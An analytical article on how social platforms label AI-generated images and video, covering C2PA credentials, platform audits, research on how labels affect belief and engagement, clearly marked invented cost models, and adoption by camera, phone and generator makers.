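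This is hard to reconcile with Meta's announced practice. According to Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule*, Meta has scanned every ad on Facebook and Instagram since 1 June 2026 and labelled those with AI-generated images or video, and advertisers can't opt out. One possible explanation is that Resemble looked for disclosures in the ads themselves, while Meta puts its label in the surrounding interface. Otherwise, Meta's system is missing nearly everything Resemble's detector finds.

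### What each platform does

Platforms label content based on creators' declarations, marks in files and their own detectors. Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X require creators to disclose realistic synthetic media, while LinkedIn relies on its general community standards, according to a 2026 summary by Everything-PR, a trade publication. These policies change often, and platforms' labeling in tests doesn't always match them.

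Meta's policy for Facebook and Instagram is to add an "AI info" label when it detects industry-standard marks or when the person posting discloses AI use. Stanusch and colleagues report that Meta's rules in June 2025 required people to label photorealistic video and realistic audio but not still images. Instagram therefore depended on reading the marks to label images, and it did this badly in Indicator's test nine months later.

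The label is also easy to miss. If someone has only edited a picture with AI, Meta puts the label in the post's menu. On fully generated posts, the researchers often had to tap or expand something to find it, and Instagram's website didn't show it. One Instagram video in their sample showed invented interviews with Iranians after the supposed fall of the government. It had no AI label, although Meta's rules required one. The creator described it as satire and added "#ai", but viewers had to expand the description to see the hashtag.

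In October 2025, YouTube had a disclosure for altered or synthetic content, but in the Post's test it was hidden in the description. *AI Labels Everywhere* (Satish M, 2026), a guide for marketers, reports that during 2026 YouTube made its labels more prominent and began to label some photorealistic AI videos whose creators hadn't disclosed them. Indicator's score of about 50% may therefore be out of date. Since 9 July, Google has also shown a "How this ad was made" panel on ads in Search, YouTube and Discover.

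C2PA lists YouTube among the platforms that display credentials, but viewers couldn't open the credentials on the Post's video. Google's 2024 plans were for camera footage, which might explain why an AI video got only a notice.

In October 2026, YouTube started to label AI-generated music, first in YouTube Music and then in the main app (Hutchinson, *YouTube labels AI-generated music*, 2026). Two weeks later, Token Runner's *The Label That Isn't There* (2026) looked at nine uploads from three acts that the music press had described as AI-made, one of them with over 30 million views. None showed the label on YouTube's public web pages. This is weak evidence of failure, because YouTube was still introducing the feature and Token Runner had no labelled song to check that its method could find a label.

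TikTok's policy allows it to label a video automatically when the creator uses TikTok's own AI effects or uploads a file with content credentials. In October 2025, Indicator found that automatic labelling worked only for videos made with TikTok's own effects. By March 2026, TikTok was labelling about a third of the files in a test that used only other companies' tools.

TikTok's official labels appear on the video in both the app and the browser, which Stanusch and colleagues consider good practice. But TikTok also accepts a hashtag or a line in the description as disclosure, and a long description can hide it. In the later study, Stanusch and colleagues found that 85% of the accounts that disclosed AI this way did so within the first 80 characters, where viewers can see it. They also noticed that TikTok seemed to be testing different wording, with "Contains AI-generated media" in place of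 "Creator labeled as AI-generated" on some posts.

LinkedIn has the best record on C2PA files, and by July 2026 it was also showing viewers the credential. The Post couldn't open a credential there in October 2025, so LinkedIn may have added this for video later or may offer it only for images. *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) reports that LinkedIn also gave users a button on 30 July 2026 to report posts that seem "like AI slop". The button relies on readers' suspicion and doesn't use provenance data.

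Pinterest promised in April 2025 to label AI images. If it has started to recognise Google's manifests since Indicator's March audit, it might now label nearly all marked images from the three companies, but nobody has tested this.

X requires creators to disclose realistic synthetic media, but there is no sign that it reads provenance credentials. It did not label the Post's video, and Science Feedback saw no labels on AI-made misinformation on X.

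Snapchat didn't label the Post's video either. On 1 August 2026, it stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, its short-video feed, although videos edited with Snapchat's own AI tools still qualify. To enforce that rule, Snapchat has to identify AI videos, and reading credentials would be an easy way to find some of them.

Reddit had no platform-wide AI policy in August 2026 and left the matter to each community's moderators, according to Compare the Cloud. None of the audits tested Reddit or Bluesky.

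## What labels do to viewers, engagement and revenue

Social platforms earn most of their money from advertising, so a label that makes people skip posts could cost them revenue. It could also earn or save them money if users, advertisers or regulators want AI content identified. A platform comes out ahead by reading credentials and showing viewers the results when:

T + A + F > E + C + M + R

The table explains the terms and gives each a yearly amount for an imaginary platform with $10 billion in advertising revenue. All the amounts are invented.

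| Term | Meaning | Invented amount |
|---|---|---|
| T | Revenue from people who trust the platform more and so use it more | $8 million |
| A | Extra spending by advertisers who value the information | $12 million |
| F | Expected fines avoided | $10 million |
| E | Revenue lost because people engage less with labelled posts | $7 million to $35 million |
| C | Cost of complaints from creators, including those who leave | $4 million |
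| M | Cost of wrong labels | $6 million |
| R | Running cost | $10 million |

To get the range for E, suppose that AI posts with readable marks make up 5% of viewing, and that a label reduces engagement with them by 7%. If revenue falls in proportion, the platform loses $35 million. Its costs then total $55 million against gains of $30 million, so labelling loses money. But someone who skips a labelled post will probably look at the next one, which also earns money. If the platform loses only a fifth of the $35 million, total costs drop to $27 million and labelling brings in slightly more than it costs.

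Nothing else differs between the two cases, so the outcome depends on E. The break-even point is where 29% of the lost engagement turns into lost revenue. Even the worst case is only 0.35% of the platform's revenue, so a slight shift in advertisers' spending could outweigh it. If AI posts made up 25% of viewing instead of 5%, E could reach $175 million.

### Whether labels change what people believe

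*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two survey experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. On average, labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. An effect of that size would move a person from the median to roughly the 40th percentile for belief.

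The wording of the label somewhat affected how much it reduced belief. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label calling the media manipulated reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34.

Every image in these experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. On a real platform, people also use AI to illustrate true stories. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, included those cases. According to LeeYouk's summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels made people less likely to believe claims with AI images, whether the claims were true or false. Participants also became more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. They seem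 to have treated the label as a judgement of whether the claim was true, which a provenance record can't establish.

Two studies of text suggest that an AI label can make a message seem less accurate without making it less persuasive. In a nationally representative British sample, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found few effects beyond the one in its title. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. The messages shifted people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written them made no significant difference. Policy arguments may be a special case, because readers can judge them without knowing who wrote them, while a photograph is useful as evidence of an event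 only if someone actually took it.

Labels may also lead viewers to trust unlabelled posts without good reason. *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) showed 877 people in Germany 12 Instagram-style posts, six of which contained AI-made or AI-altered images. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of the AI images by about 0.27 standard deviations and raised that of unlabelled images by about 0.05.

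That is a small effect, but most AI posts on some platforms have no label. If an unlabelled fake gains the same 0.05, labelling fewer than one in six AI posts would make AI posts more believable on average. In Science Feedback's European sample, 16.5% of AI-made misinformation had a visible label, just under one in six. The true break-even point is probably lower, since people who rarely see labels have less reason to infer anything from a missing one.

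Researchers have studied credential displays much less than AI labels. The main experiment is *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), by Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, some of them from Adobe. People in the US and UK rated posts in a mock Twitter-like feed, first without provenance information and then with it. The information often made them doubt deceptive media. But when a record was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest media. A platform risks the same effect if it resizes media and then shows that the copies failed the provenance check. Everyone saw the plain feed first, so practice may explain part of the change.

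More detailed disclosures don't reliably increase trust either. LeeYouk built a feed in which creators could disclose their source images, prompts and the regions they had altered, and tested it with 15 creators and 15 viewers. Viewers used the disclosures, but approving of a disclosure did not consistently lead them to trust the picture. LeeYouk also cites an experiment on news in which detailed AI disclosures led readers to check sources more but reduced trust and subscriptions, even though participants had said they preferred the detail.

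Most of these experiments measured trust in a post, but T depends on trust in the platform. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in other user studies generally valued AI labels and wanted all AI content labelled. That is some reason to think T is positive, but people often say they want features that they then ignore.

### How many people open a label

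Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports figures for 29 days in October 2024. They exclude ads, except for a small number of posts that users had paid to boost.

| App | Times the "AI info" label appeared | Actions, such as clicks | Actions per appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Over 1 trillion | Over 60 million | About 0.006% |
| Facebook | Over 380 billion | Over 26 million | About 0.007% |
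| Threads | Over 150 million | Over 480,000 | About 0.3% |

In *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, Sørensen reports that Michael Wessel of Copenhagen Business School takes these figures to mean that about 0.006% of users engaged with the labels. That isn't quite right, because the same person can see thousands of labels in a month. Meta also counts a view whenever the label loads, even if nobody notices it. Engagement looks higher when counted by post, with about 4% of the labelled Instagram posts getting at least one action.

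People can read the words "AI info" without tapping them, so a low click rate doesn't prove that a label has no effect. But viewers have to open a credential display to learn who signed the file. If they open it about as often as they open Meta's label, it will barely reduce engagement on a platform, and few people other than journalists and researchers will learn anything from it.

Prominent marks can fail too. In December 2025, The New York Times described a video that appeared to show a man in India preparing biryani with gutter water. The video had Sora's visible watermark, and its creator said it was AI-generated. Accounts on X and Facebook still spread it with comments that treated it as real, according to the article (republished in Malaysia by The Star as *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*).

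### Likes, shares and views

The best evidence that labels reduce engagement is *Made with AI* (Carney, Riveros and Tully, 2024), a working paper since published in the *Journal of Consumer Research*. It compared engagement on TikTok before and after the platform began to require AI disclosures, then used eight experiments to find out why engagement changed. The TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*. Disclosed posts received 7 to 8% fewer likes and 7% fewer comments and shares combined.

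Carney and colleagues attribute the penalty to viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they thought the creator had made less effort. The researchers rule out poor quality and a general dislike of AI as explanations. The penalty disappeared when the AI tool seemed to need skill and work.

The TikTok data alone can't prove this, because creators chose what to disclose, and the AI tools and TikTok's feed were changing at the same time. Experiments avoid those problems, but their participants know they are in a study. The two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses and show an effect in the same direction, so the finding is fairly convincing for creators who have a following. It may not apply to accounts that post only AI videos, because their viewers have no bond with a person to lose.

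Wessel and two colleagues found much larger effects in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* (2026). In two online experiments, a total of 696 people viewed Instagram profiles whose content was labelled as human-made, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. An "AI-generated" label lowered emotional engagement by about 46 percentage points for emotional posts, such as a travel influencer's sunset, and by about 27 points for informational posts. Labels for AI-enhanced content reduced engagement by roughly half as much in both cases.

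These figures come from people reporting how they felt after seeing a label in a study about labels, so they don't mean that a platform would lose 46% of its likes. On a phone, many people would scroll past a label without noticing it.

Other experiments found little or no drop in engagement. In Wittenberg's study, the plain "AI-generated" label had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested labels with different amounts of detail on 105 people. More detail made the label seem more transparent but didn't change engagement.

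Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes an experiment in which 479 people on a Chinese survey platform saw a screenshot of a TikTok video introducing a product. Those who saw an AI notice rated the content lower in quality but were more inclined to engage with it, perhaps out of curiosity.

Carney's explanation could reconcile some of these results. A label should do the most damage where people follow a creator for personal reasons, and less on a product video or a shocking image from a stranger. Carney also measured actual likes, while the other studies relied on what people said they felt or would do.

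Comparing labelled and unlabelled posts can't by itself establish whether labels change engagement. *Labeling AI-generated Content on Short-Form Video Platforms* (Kuipers, 2025), a master's thesis at TU Delft, made this comparison for 12,315 TikToks and YouTube Shorts with AI-related hashtags. Most differences in likes, comments, shares and views were negligible. The exception was the median view count on TikTok, which was higher for videos with a creator's label than for those without one (effect size r = 0.11, barely above the usual threshold for a small effect).

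This doesn't show that labels attract viewers. Creators who follow the rules may also be more experienced or have more followers. In a sample that Kuipers checked by hand, TikTok's rules required a label on 151 of 154 labelled videos but on only 74 of 154 unlabelled ones, so the comparison was partly between AI videos and ordinary videos with an AI hashtag. On YouTube, only 0.8% of the labelled videos showed the label in the player, so viewers' reactions to a label probably don't explain the difference between the two groups.

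These studies measure engagement with individual posts, but a platform's revenue depends on how much people use the whole app, so none of them measures E. If a viewer skips a labelled video and watches another, the creator loses a view but the platform may lose nothing. To measure E, a platform could hide labels from a random group of users for a few months and compare time spent and advertising revenue. Platforms routinely test other features this way, but none appears to have published such a test of AI labels.

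Creators have a clearer reason than platforms to avoid labels. One creator of finance posts told LeeYouk that viewers might see an AI label, assume the entire post was AI-generated and scroll past. The creator had used AI to extend magazine images to fit a layout and had not disclosed it. The same fear may be one reason so many TikTok creators leave AI posts unlabelled. A platform can label posts without creators' cooperation by reading marks in files, but creators may then get labels they didn't ask for.

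### The "Made with AI" label

Creators' anger at Meta in 2024 traces back to an edited video of President Biden. In May 2023, a Facebook user posted real footage of Biden and his granddaughter exchanging "I Voted" stickers, edited to loop one moment so that it looked inappropriate. Meta left it up. In February 2024, Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, agreed that the video didn't break the manipulated media policy, because nobody had used AI to alter it.

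The Oversight Board thought Meta's manipulated media policy was too narrow. It urged Meta to cover media altered by any method, and to label such media instead of removing it when it broke no other rule, according to the board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. Meta announced its own plans for AI labels that same February and began labeling posts "Made with AI" in May.

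Photographers soon found Meta's "Made with AI" label on real photographs. The Jerusalem Post reported that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, complained about the label on one of his pictures and suspected that Photoshop had triggered it. According to Digital Camera World's *Meta updates its "Made with AI" labels after backlash*, even minor Photoshop edits could trigger it.

Advertisers had reason to worry too. *Pulling the Curtain Back Too Far?* (June 2024), by the advertising agency Razorfish, told brands to look for steps in their production that might cause "false positives", and warned that audiences might penalise labelled posts even if Meta's algorithm didn't.

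In July, Meta said its systems had applied the label to pictures with only small edits because retouching tools had added industry-standard AI marks to them. It conceded that the labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", as quoted in Storyboard18's *Meta revises AI-generated image labels on its social media platforms*. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" and said people could click for more information, but Storyboard18 reported that clicking revealed nothing extra about the image. Razorfish noted that only the wording had changed. Laptop Mag's *Is that Instagram photo AI?* (2024) reports another revision in September.

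In Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, Meta presents the new wording as a way to cover content either made or edited with AI. But "AI info" is a vaguer label. It no longer implies that a photographer faked a picture, but viewers also can't tell from it whether the picture is fake. Gong, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that unclear labels can make people uncomfortable enough to avoid the content, so vagueness may not protect engagement.

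The marks were generally accurate, since the photographers had used tools with AI features. Meta's mistake was to use the same phrase for a retouched photograph and a wholly generated image. C2PA's digital source type has separate values for the two, so a platform that reads the field can label them differently. Instead, Meta softened the wording for everything and later moved the label on edited pictures into the post's menu.

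The episode is good evidence that C and M are real costs. Professional photographers are a small share of Instagram's users, but they are good at getting press coverage and supply the kind of pictures Instagram wants.

### Advertisers, spam and feed controls

Advertisers could affect the payoff from labeling because they may dislike labels on their own ads and may also dislike having their ads appear next to AI junk.

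The evidence on how viewers respond to AI labels is mixed. MediaScience, a research company, tested four kinds of AI label on video ads in 2026 and found no decline in any measure of performance, according to TV Tech's *Study: AI Labeling Does Not Hurt Video Ad Performance*. Viewers did notice the labels, since more of them realised that AI had made the ad. The researchers limit their conclusion to well-made ads. *Made with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of Instagram ads, however, recommends that advertisers limit their use of AI on social media because disclosure will make it more visible.

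Advertisers may also overestimate how much their audience likes AI ads. PPC Land (2026) cites research by the Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, that found a 37-point gap between how advertisers thought young people felt about AI ads and how young people said they felt. An advertiser who learns this might use less AI or ask for a smaller label.

Platforms have mostly chosen discreet labels for ads. In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta says it puts a label next to "Sponsored" or in the three-dot menu when advertisers create or significantly edit a video with its AI tools. Google added an AI label setting to five advertising products in July 2026, but in its documentation it made advertisers responsible for disclosure and warned that using the setting didn't guarantee legal compliance. This shifts part of the cost of errors and fines from Google to advertisers.

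The second concern, about what appears next to an ad, could give platforms a reason to label AI posts. Making such posts to collect clicks has become "a cottage industry", according to EMARKETER's *Meta's AI disclosure pact will reel in AI slop*. If they drive away users or make advertisers nervous, a platform needs to find them, and credentials are a cheap way to find the ones that still carry them. But nobody seems to have published how much extra advertisers would pay to avoid AI posts, so A could be anywhere from negligible to decisive.

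Feed controls also depend on knowing which videos are AI-made. In November 2025, TikTok promised tools to let people choose how much AI content they see, which it can't honour without that information. A person who chooses to see less AI content and still sees plenty of it will probably trust TikTok less than if it had never offered the control.

Rijsbosch and colleagues also point out that labelling can help platforms manage low-quality AI content. However, a platform can use credentials to rank posts or fight spam without telling viewers. It then gets some of A and avoids most of E and C, but still incurs R. This could explain why many companies, according to Adobe's Andy Parsons, read C2PA data only internally. Feed controls and spam filters are therefore a stronger reason to read credentials than to show them to viewers.

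### Companies that also make generators

Several platforms belong to companies that also make AI generators. Google owns YouTube and makes Gemini, and Meta owns Instagram and makes Meta AI. TikTok's sister product CapCut generates images and video, and Grok is closely tied to X. These companies can profit when people create AI posts and again when others watch them. If a label lowers a post's reach, creators may use the company's generator less, a cost the inequality leaves out.

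The conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't predict behaviour very well. Rijsbosch and colleagues found machine-readable AI marks in their test files from Gemini, Meta AI, CapCut and Grok. A company determined to keep AI posts unlabelled would be unlikely to add marks that other platforms can detect.

A company that wanted to favour its own generator would label rivals' files and leave its own unlabelled. YouTube's results in Indicator's March audit fit that pattern slightly, since it labelled all of OpenAI's files. But TikTok at first did the opposite, labelling only videos made with its own tool, and Pinterest missed Google's files despite having no obvious reason to protect Google.

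When Google agreed to sign the EU's code on marking and labelling AI content, it warned that overlapping labels and legal disclosures could make it harder for people to get clear context. The warning has some merit, since people misread labels in experiments. But Google also sells AI advertising tools, and fewer labels would suit that business.

### Does engagement explain the missing labels?

Alon Yamin, the chief executive of Copyleaks, told the Times that platforms had no financial incentive to restrict AI videos as long as users kept clicking on them. He also said that moderating them was "not a major priority" in the short term. Copyleaks sells AI detection, so Yamin has an interest in platforms doing more. His two statements are different explanations, since a company may avoid labels because they reduce engagement or just because it has more pressing work.

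The argument that platforms limit labels to protect engagement rests mainly on how the labels look. Wessel argues that many platforms deliberately make labels easy to overlook so that they can meet transparency rules without viewers noticing. Meta's menus and YouTube's old notice in the video description fit this argument well. The Times also reported that some labels appeared only after thousands or even millions of people had watched a video, by which time most of the engagement had already happened.

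Other decisions don't fit the idea that platforms avoid labels to protect engagement. TikTok puts its label on the video itself. In May 2026, YouTube announced that it would move its label to just below the player on ordinary videos and onto the picture in Shorts. Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in Spotlight, which gives up far more engagement than a label would. All four platforms in Rijsbosch's 2026 audit now apply some labels automatically, although they labelled only 61% of uploads that carried standard marks. New EU rules took effect in August 2026, so platforms may still dislike losing engagement but fear fines more.

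Engagement explains platforms' behavior least well when they label one generator's files and miss another's, because viewers' likes and shares don't depend on which metadata field the generator used. Incompatible software explains this pattern much better, and low priority explains why nobody had fixed the incompatibility.

Fear of mislabelling explains Meta's retreat in 2024. It also helps explain why YouTube lets creators remove a label that came from its new internal detection system but not one based on more reliable signals. It is a poor reason to ignore a signed statement that a file is fully AI-generated, because such a statement is much less likely to be wrong than a detector's result. YouTube has not always been so careful. Of the 154 labelled Shorts that Kuipers checked, 105 didn't need a label under YouTube's own rules, nearly all because they were clearly unrealistic. Kuipers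 couldn't tell whether YouTube or the creators had added those labels. Most were hidden in the description, so the mistakes probably annoyed few people.

Meta told the Times that it couldn't label every AI-generated video because the technology was changing fast. That reasonably explains missing labels on unmarked files, but not why Instagram labelled only 14% of images from companies that mark their output.

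Low priority is probably the best general explanation, although it is hard to separate from revenue, because companies give low priority to work that earns them little. In the invented example, labelling gained $3 million or lost $25 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue. In either case, a manager could reasonably postpone the work until next year. Engagement probably matters more once a platform has decided to add a label and is choosing its size and position.

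Most platforms don't show credentials even on camera photographs, which is the clearest evidence against lost engagement as the main reason for leaving them off. None of these studies suggests that people avoid a photograph because a camera maker has signed it, and a small "Cr" icon wouldn't indicate that AI was involved.

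## Why each company waits for the others

A platform that showed credentials on camera photographs would probably lose little engagement, but for now it would also gain little, because few of the photographs it receives have credentials. Camera makers can sign every picture, but they have little to gain by doing so, because most people will never see the signature unless a platform displays it.

A simple multiplication shows how much each company depends on the rest. The share of posts whose origin a viewer learns equals:

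share signed × share preserved × share read × share displayed × share noticed

Each share is a fraction of the posts that passed the previous step. "Preserved" means the manifest is still in the file when the platform could check it. With invented shares of 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, viewers would learn the origin of 1.2% of posts.

| Step | Who mainly controls it | Invented share | Result if this share alone doubled |
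|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Camera makers, generators | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Preserved | Editing software, phones, upload apps | 0.4 | 2.4% |
| Read | Platform | 0.6 | 2.0% (the share can't exceed 1) |
| Displayed | Platform | 0.5 | 2.4% |
| Noticed | Viewers, and the platform's designers | 0.2 | 2.4% |

Doubling any one share adds at most 1.2 percentage points to the proportion of posts that viewers learn something about. If camera makers and generators signed every post instead of half of them, viewers would still learn nothing about 97.6% of posts. Doubling a share helps much more when the rest of the chain works. If the other four shares were each 0.9, doubling the share that viewers notice would raise the proportion from 13% to 26%.

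Platforms can do more alone than anyone else because they fully control two steps, reading credentials and displaying them. A platform that did both for every credential it received would raise the result to 4%.

Most of the invented shares are probably too high. IPTC's November scan found manifests in 0.54% of images on news sites, and Instagram users acted on Meta's "AI info" label about 0.006% of the times it appeared. If viewers had to open a credential to learn a post's origin, and opened it at that same rate, they would learn the origin about four times per million views, even if the other four shares stayed the same.

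### The cost of going first

Suppose a generator can sign its files and a platform can display the credentials. Doing its part would cost each company $1 million, and each would gain $3 million a year, but only if both acted. If both act, each comes out $2 million ahead. If only one acts, it loses $1 million and the other loses nothing. Economists call this a coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, both companies acting and neither acting, because in either case a company that changes course alone ends up worse off.

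In this example, going first is worthwhile only if the other company is more than one-third likely to follow. If the chain has five companies and all of them must act, each of the other four would have to be about 76% likely to act, assuming they decide independently.

Credentials also have a network effect, meaning that they become more useful as more people use them. As more cameras sign their files, platforms have more credentials to read, and camera makers have a better reason to add signing when more platforms read them. Such a technology can spread very slowly for years and then quickly.

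Even a company that expects everyone to adopt credentials eventually may prefer to adopt them late, because it can benefit from the early companies' spending. C2PA tells organisations to put a plain-language explanation next to credentials, since most of the public won't know the standard yet. The first large platform to explain the "Cr" icon to its users will therefore also be teaching its rivals' users. Late adopters also get better software and fewer incompatible manifests.

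Waiting for others is not the whole explanation, though. Indicator found that Google and Meta often didn't label files from their own generators, which they could have done without waiting for another company. This fits low priority better than a coordination problem, although the two go together, since work that is useful only when other companies act is easy to postpone.

### Why a missing credential raises little suspicion

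The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that honest sellers will disclose what they know about their goods even if no law or agreement makes them. Suppose four photographers each have one picture to sell, and the pictures are worth $100, $75, $50 and $25 to a buyer who knows their history. Buyers who don't know the history pay the average, $62.50, so the photographers with the $100 and $75 pictures do better by revealing it. The remaining pictures are then worth $37.50 on average, so the photographer with the $50 picture reveals its history too. Buyers can now infer that any silent seller has a $25 picture.

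By this reasoning, credentials should spread without help once a few respected photographers and publishers use them, but only if adding them takes no money or effort, buyers see them, and they stay attached to the pictures.

If disclosing costs $30 per picture, the first photographer still discloses and nets $70. The other three kinds of picture then average $50. The second photographer would net only $45 by disclosing, so disclosure stops with the first. In practice, disclosing means paying for certificates and software, and it is sometimes dangerous. *Apple's Verified Photography System* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Apple's concern that signing with their own credentials puts photographers who work in conflict zones in a difficult position.

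Next, suppose disclosure is cheap but only 1.2% of buyers see it, the share calculated above. A photographer with a $100 picture then gains 45 cents (1.2% of $37.50) by being the first to disclose.

Stripping also weakens the incentive to disclose, because the pictures without a credential then include many good ones that lost theirs. Suppose disclosure is free and buyers look for credentials, but 60% of credentials are stripped before the pictures reach buyers. If the top two photographers disclose, the average picture without a credential is worth $56.25. The third photographer then has no reason to disclose, and the fourth sells $25 pictures for more than twice what they are worth.

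Viewers may infer the opposite of what the theory assumes. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that AI labels on some posts made the rest look slightly more authentic. If that holds, someone posting a fake does better by leaving it unlabeled.

Privacy advocates worry about what happens if the theory starts to work. The World Privacy Forum, a research group, warns that the absence of C2PA data can itself count against a file. In an interview with Goldman (2025) for Fortune, Kate Kaye of the same group asked who decides which sources count as trusted. The article noted that content from people who don't opt in could be marked less trustworthy. The worry is reasonable, because missing credentials would look the same whether someone was hiding from a government or hiding a forgery. For now, few platforms give viewers enough information to suspect either person.

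### Cameras, phones and generators

Companies whose products create files have adopted content provenance credentials faster than companies that distribute those files. Most of the camera dates below come from ImgKey (2026), an anonymous website that isn't reliable on every date. However, Women's Agenda's *Phones could soon prove photos are real* also reports that Sony, Canon and Nikon cameras use the standard.

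| Date | Product | What its maker added |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Leica M11-P | Credentials, on by default |
| 2024 | Several Sony Alpha cameras | Credentials, depending on the model |
| 2024 | Canon EOS R5 Mark II | Credentials, if the photographer turns them on |
| 2024 | OpenAI's DALL·E 3, later ImageGen and Sora | Credentials on AI images, then video |
| January 2025 | Samsung Galaxy S25 | Credentials |
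| 2025 | Google Pixel 10 | Credentials in the phone's camera |
| Late 2025 | Google's Nano Banana Pro | Credentials alongside the SynthID watermark |
| September 2026 | iPhone 18 Pro | Apple's own Reference Image, if the photographer turns it on |

Whether a camera signs photos by default matters as much as when signing becomes available. If signing is off by default and the owner never finds the setting, the camera does not add to the share of photos that are signed.

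C2PA launched its conformance programme on 4 June 2025, partly to make products that handle credentials work together. It assesses products that write credentials, products that read them, and the certificate authorities that issue the signing certificates. The programme has two security levels, and the Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The programme should make credentials easier for platforms to read, since they can test against fewer variations.

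Only thirty-one companies got products approved in a little over eleven months. At that pace, the 120 others that had expressed interest would need more than three and a half years, though C2PA expects the pace to increase drastically.

Apple is the most important company outside the shared system. It was already recording AI edits in photo metadata in 2024, but in its own way, according to 9to5Mac. In a September 2026 post on its security blog, Apple (2026) criticised C2PA-based systems for attaching provenance after capture. It objected that an attacker can compromise the record at any point in the editing chain and that viewers cannot detect when this has happened.

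Reference Image avoids this problem by leaving edits out. The signed picture sits beside the ordinary, editable photograph and always has the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't tell whether two such pictures came from one phone. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls this the most reliable capture method yet. Gregory worked on C2PA's guiding principles and had a briefing from Apple before the launch.

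Apple is right that readers of a C2PA record have to trust the editing software. But a newspaper also needs to explain its crop, and the image the sensor captured can't show who cropped it or why.

For platforms, Reference Image is one more format to support. In its launch announcement, Apple (2026) says third-party apps can display reference images through interfaces in iOS, iPadOS and macOS 27, but these don't help someone viewing a post on an Android phone. The supply of reference images will also be limited at first, because the feature works only on the main camera of the two iPhone 18 Pro models. MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that, at launch, Apple would not offer it in China or allow people to capture reference images in the EU.

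Gregory's history shows how long companies can wait. The human rights organisation WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which makes privacy software, began building tools for verifiable photographs about fifteen years ago, in response to claims that real footage from places like Syria was fake. They wanted a "proof mode" on every camera and talked to many large technology companies, including Apple in about 2016. Gregory says they were too early, and that generative AI has since made the problem far more urgent.

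### Joining the committee before showing credentials

Twitter joined C2PA in May 2021, three months after the coalition was founded, but later left. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined the steering committee between February and September 2024. At the time, Adobe was writing about deepfakes and the approaching US election. Joining was an easy announcement for a company that wanted to be seen doing something about deepfakes.

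Joining the standards committee is much cheaper than changing an upload system used by a billion people. It also gives a company influence over what it may later have to build. For example, a platform on the committee can object to a manifest structure that its software could not easily read, or argue about which signers belong on the trust list. If credentials fail, the platform has lost some staff time and fees.

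Meta's record shows that C2PA membership can be a poor predictor of adoption. In September 2024, C2PA announced that Meta had joined and said this commitment would increase transparency for people using Meta's apps. Eighteen months later, Instagram did worst of the five platforms in Indicator's audit, and Meta AI still did not seem to use C2PA.

TikTok did things in a different order, promising in 2024 to read credentials on uploads and moving up from general member to the steering committee only in July 2026. C2PA says TikTok will help guide technical development, and presents the company's labelling experience as its main contribution. TikTok's labelling was still patchy, but that experience is a better qualification than most members had when they joined.

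The timing suggests that regulation mattered too. C2PA announced TikTok's move on 27 July, six days before new EU labelling rules took effect, and Google had said three days earlier that it would sign the EU's code on marking AI content. A company preparing for those rules has a reason to help write the standard it may use to comply. TikTok cited transparency, education and responsible creativity, which don't rule out a regulatory motive.

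Membership may still help companies move at the same time. In May 2026, Google said Meta planned to use credentials to label camera-captured media on Instagram. A picture from a supported Pixel phone may then appear as verified camera content, according to Windows Report's *Google Expands AI Verification Tools Across Gemini, Search, Chrome, and Pixel*. A deal like this solves the coordination problem for two companies, because Google knows somebody will show the credentials and Meta knows there will be files that carry them. If Meta carries out the plan, Instagram will go beyond AI labels for the first time.

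### SynthID and C2PA

Google promotes a second way to mark AI content, its SynthID watermark. It has put the watermark in more than 100 billion images and videos, according to Tarre's *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (2026). Nvidia adopted SynthID in 2025. OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs followed in May 2026, according to Beebom (2026), and Apple in June, according to TechTrendsKE's *Apple Adopts SynthID to Label AI-Generated Photos in iOS 27* (2026). Apple says it will add the watermark to most edited images, depending on the edit, through a software update due before the end of 2026.

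Apple has adopted Google's watermark, which marks AI edits and works without a shared list of trusted signers. But it has declined to build its camera system on C2PA because it wants to control how its cameras prove that a photograph is real.

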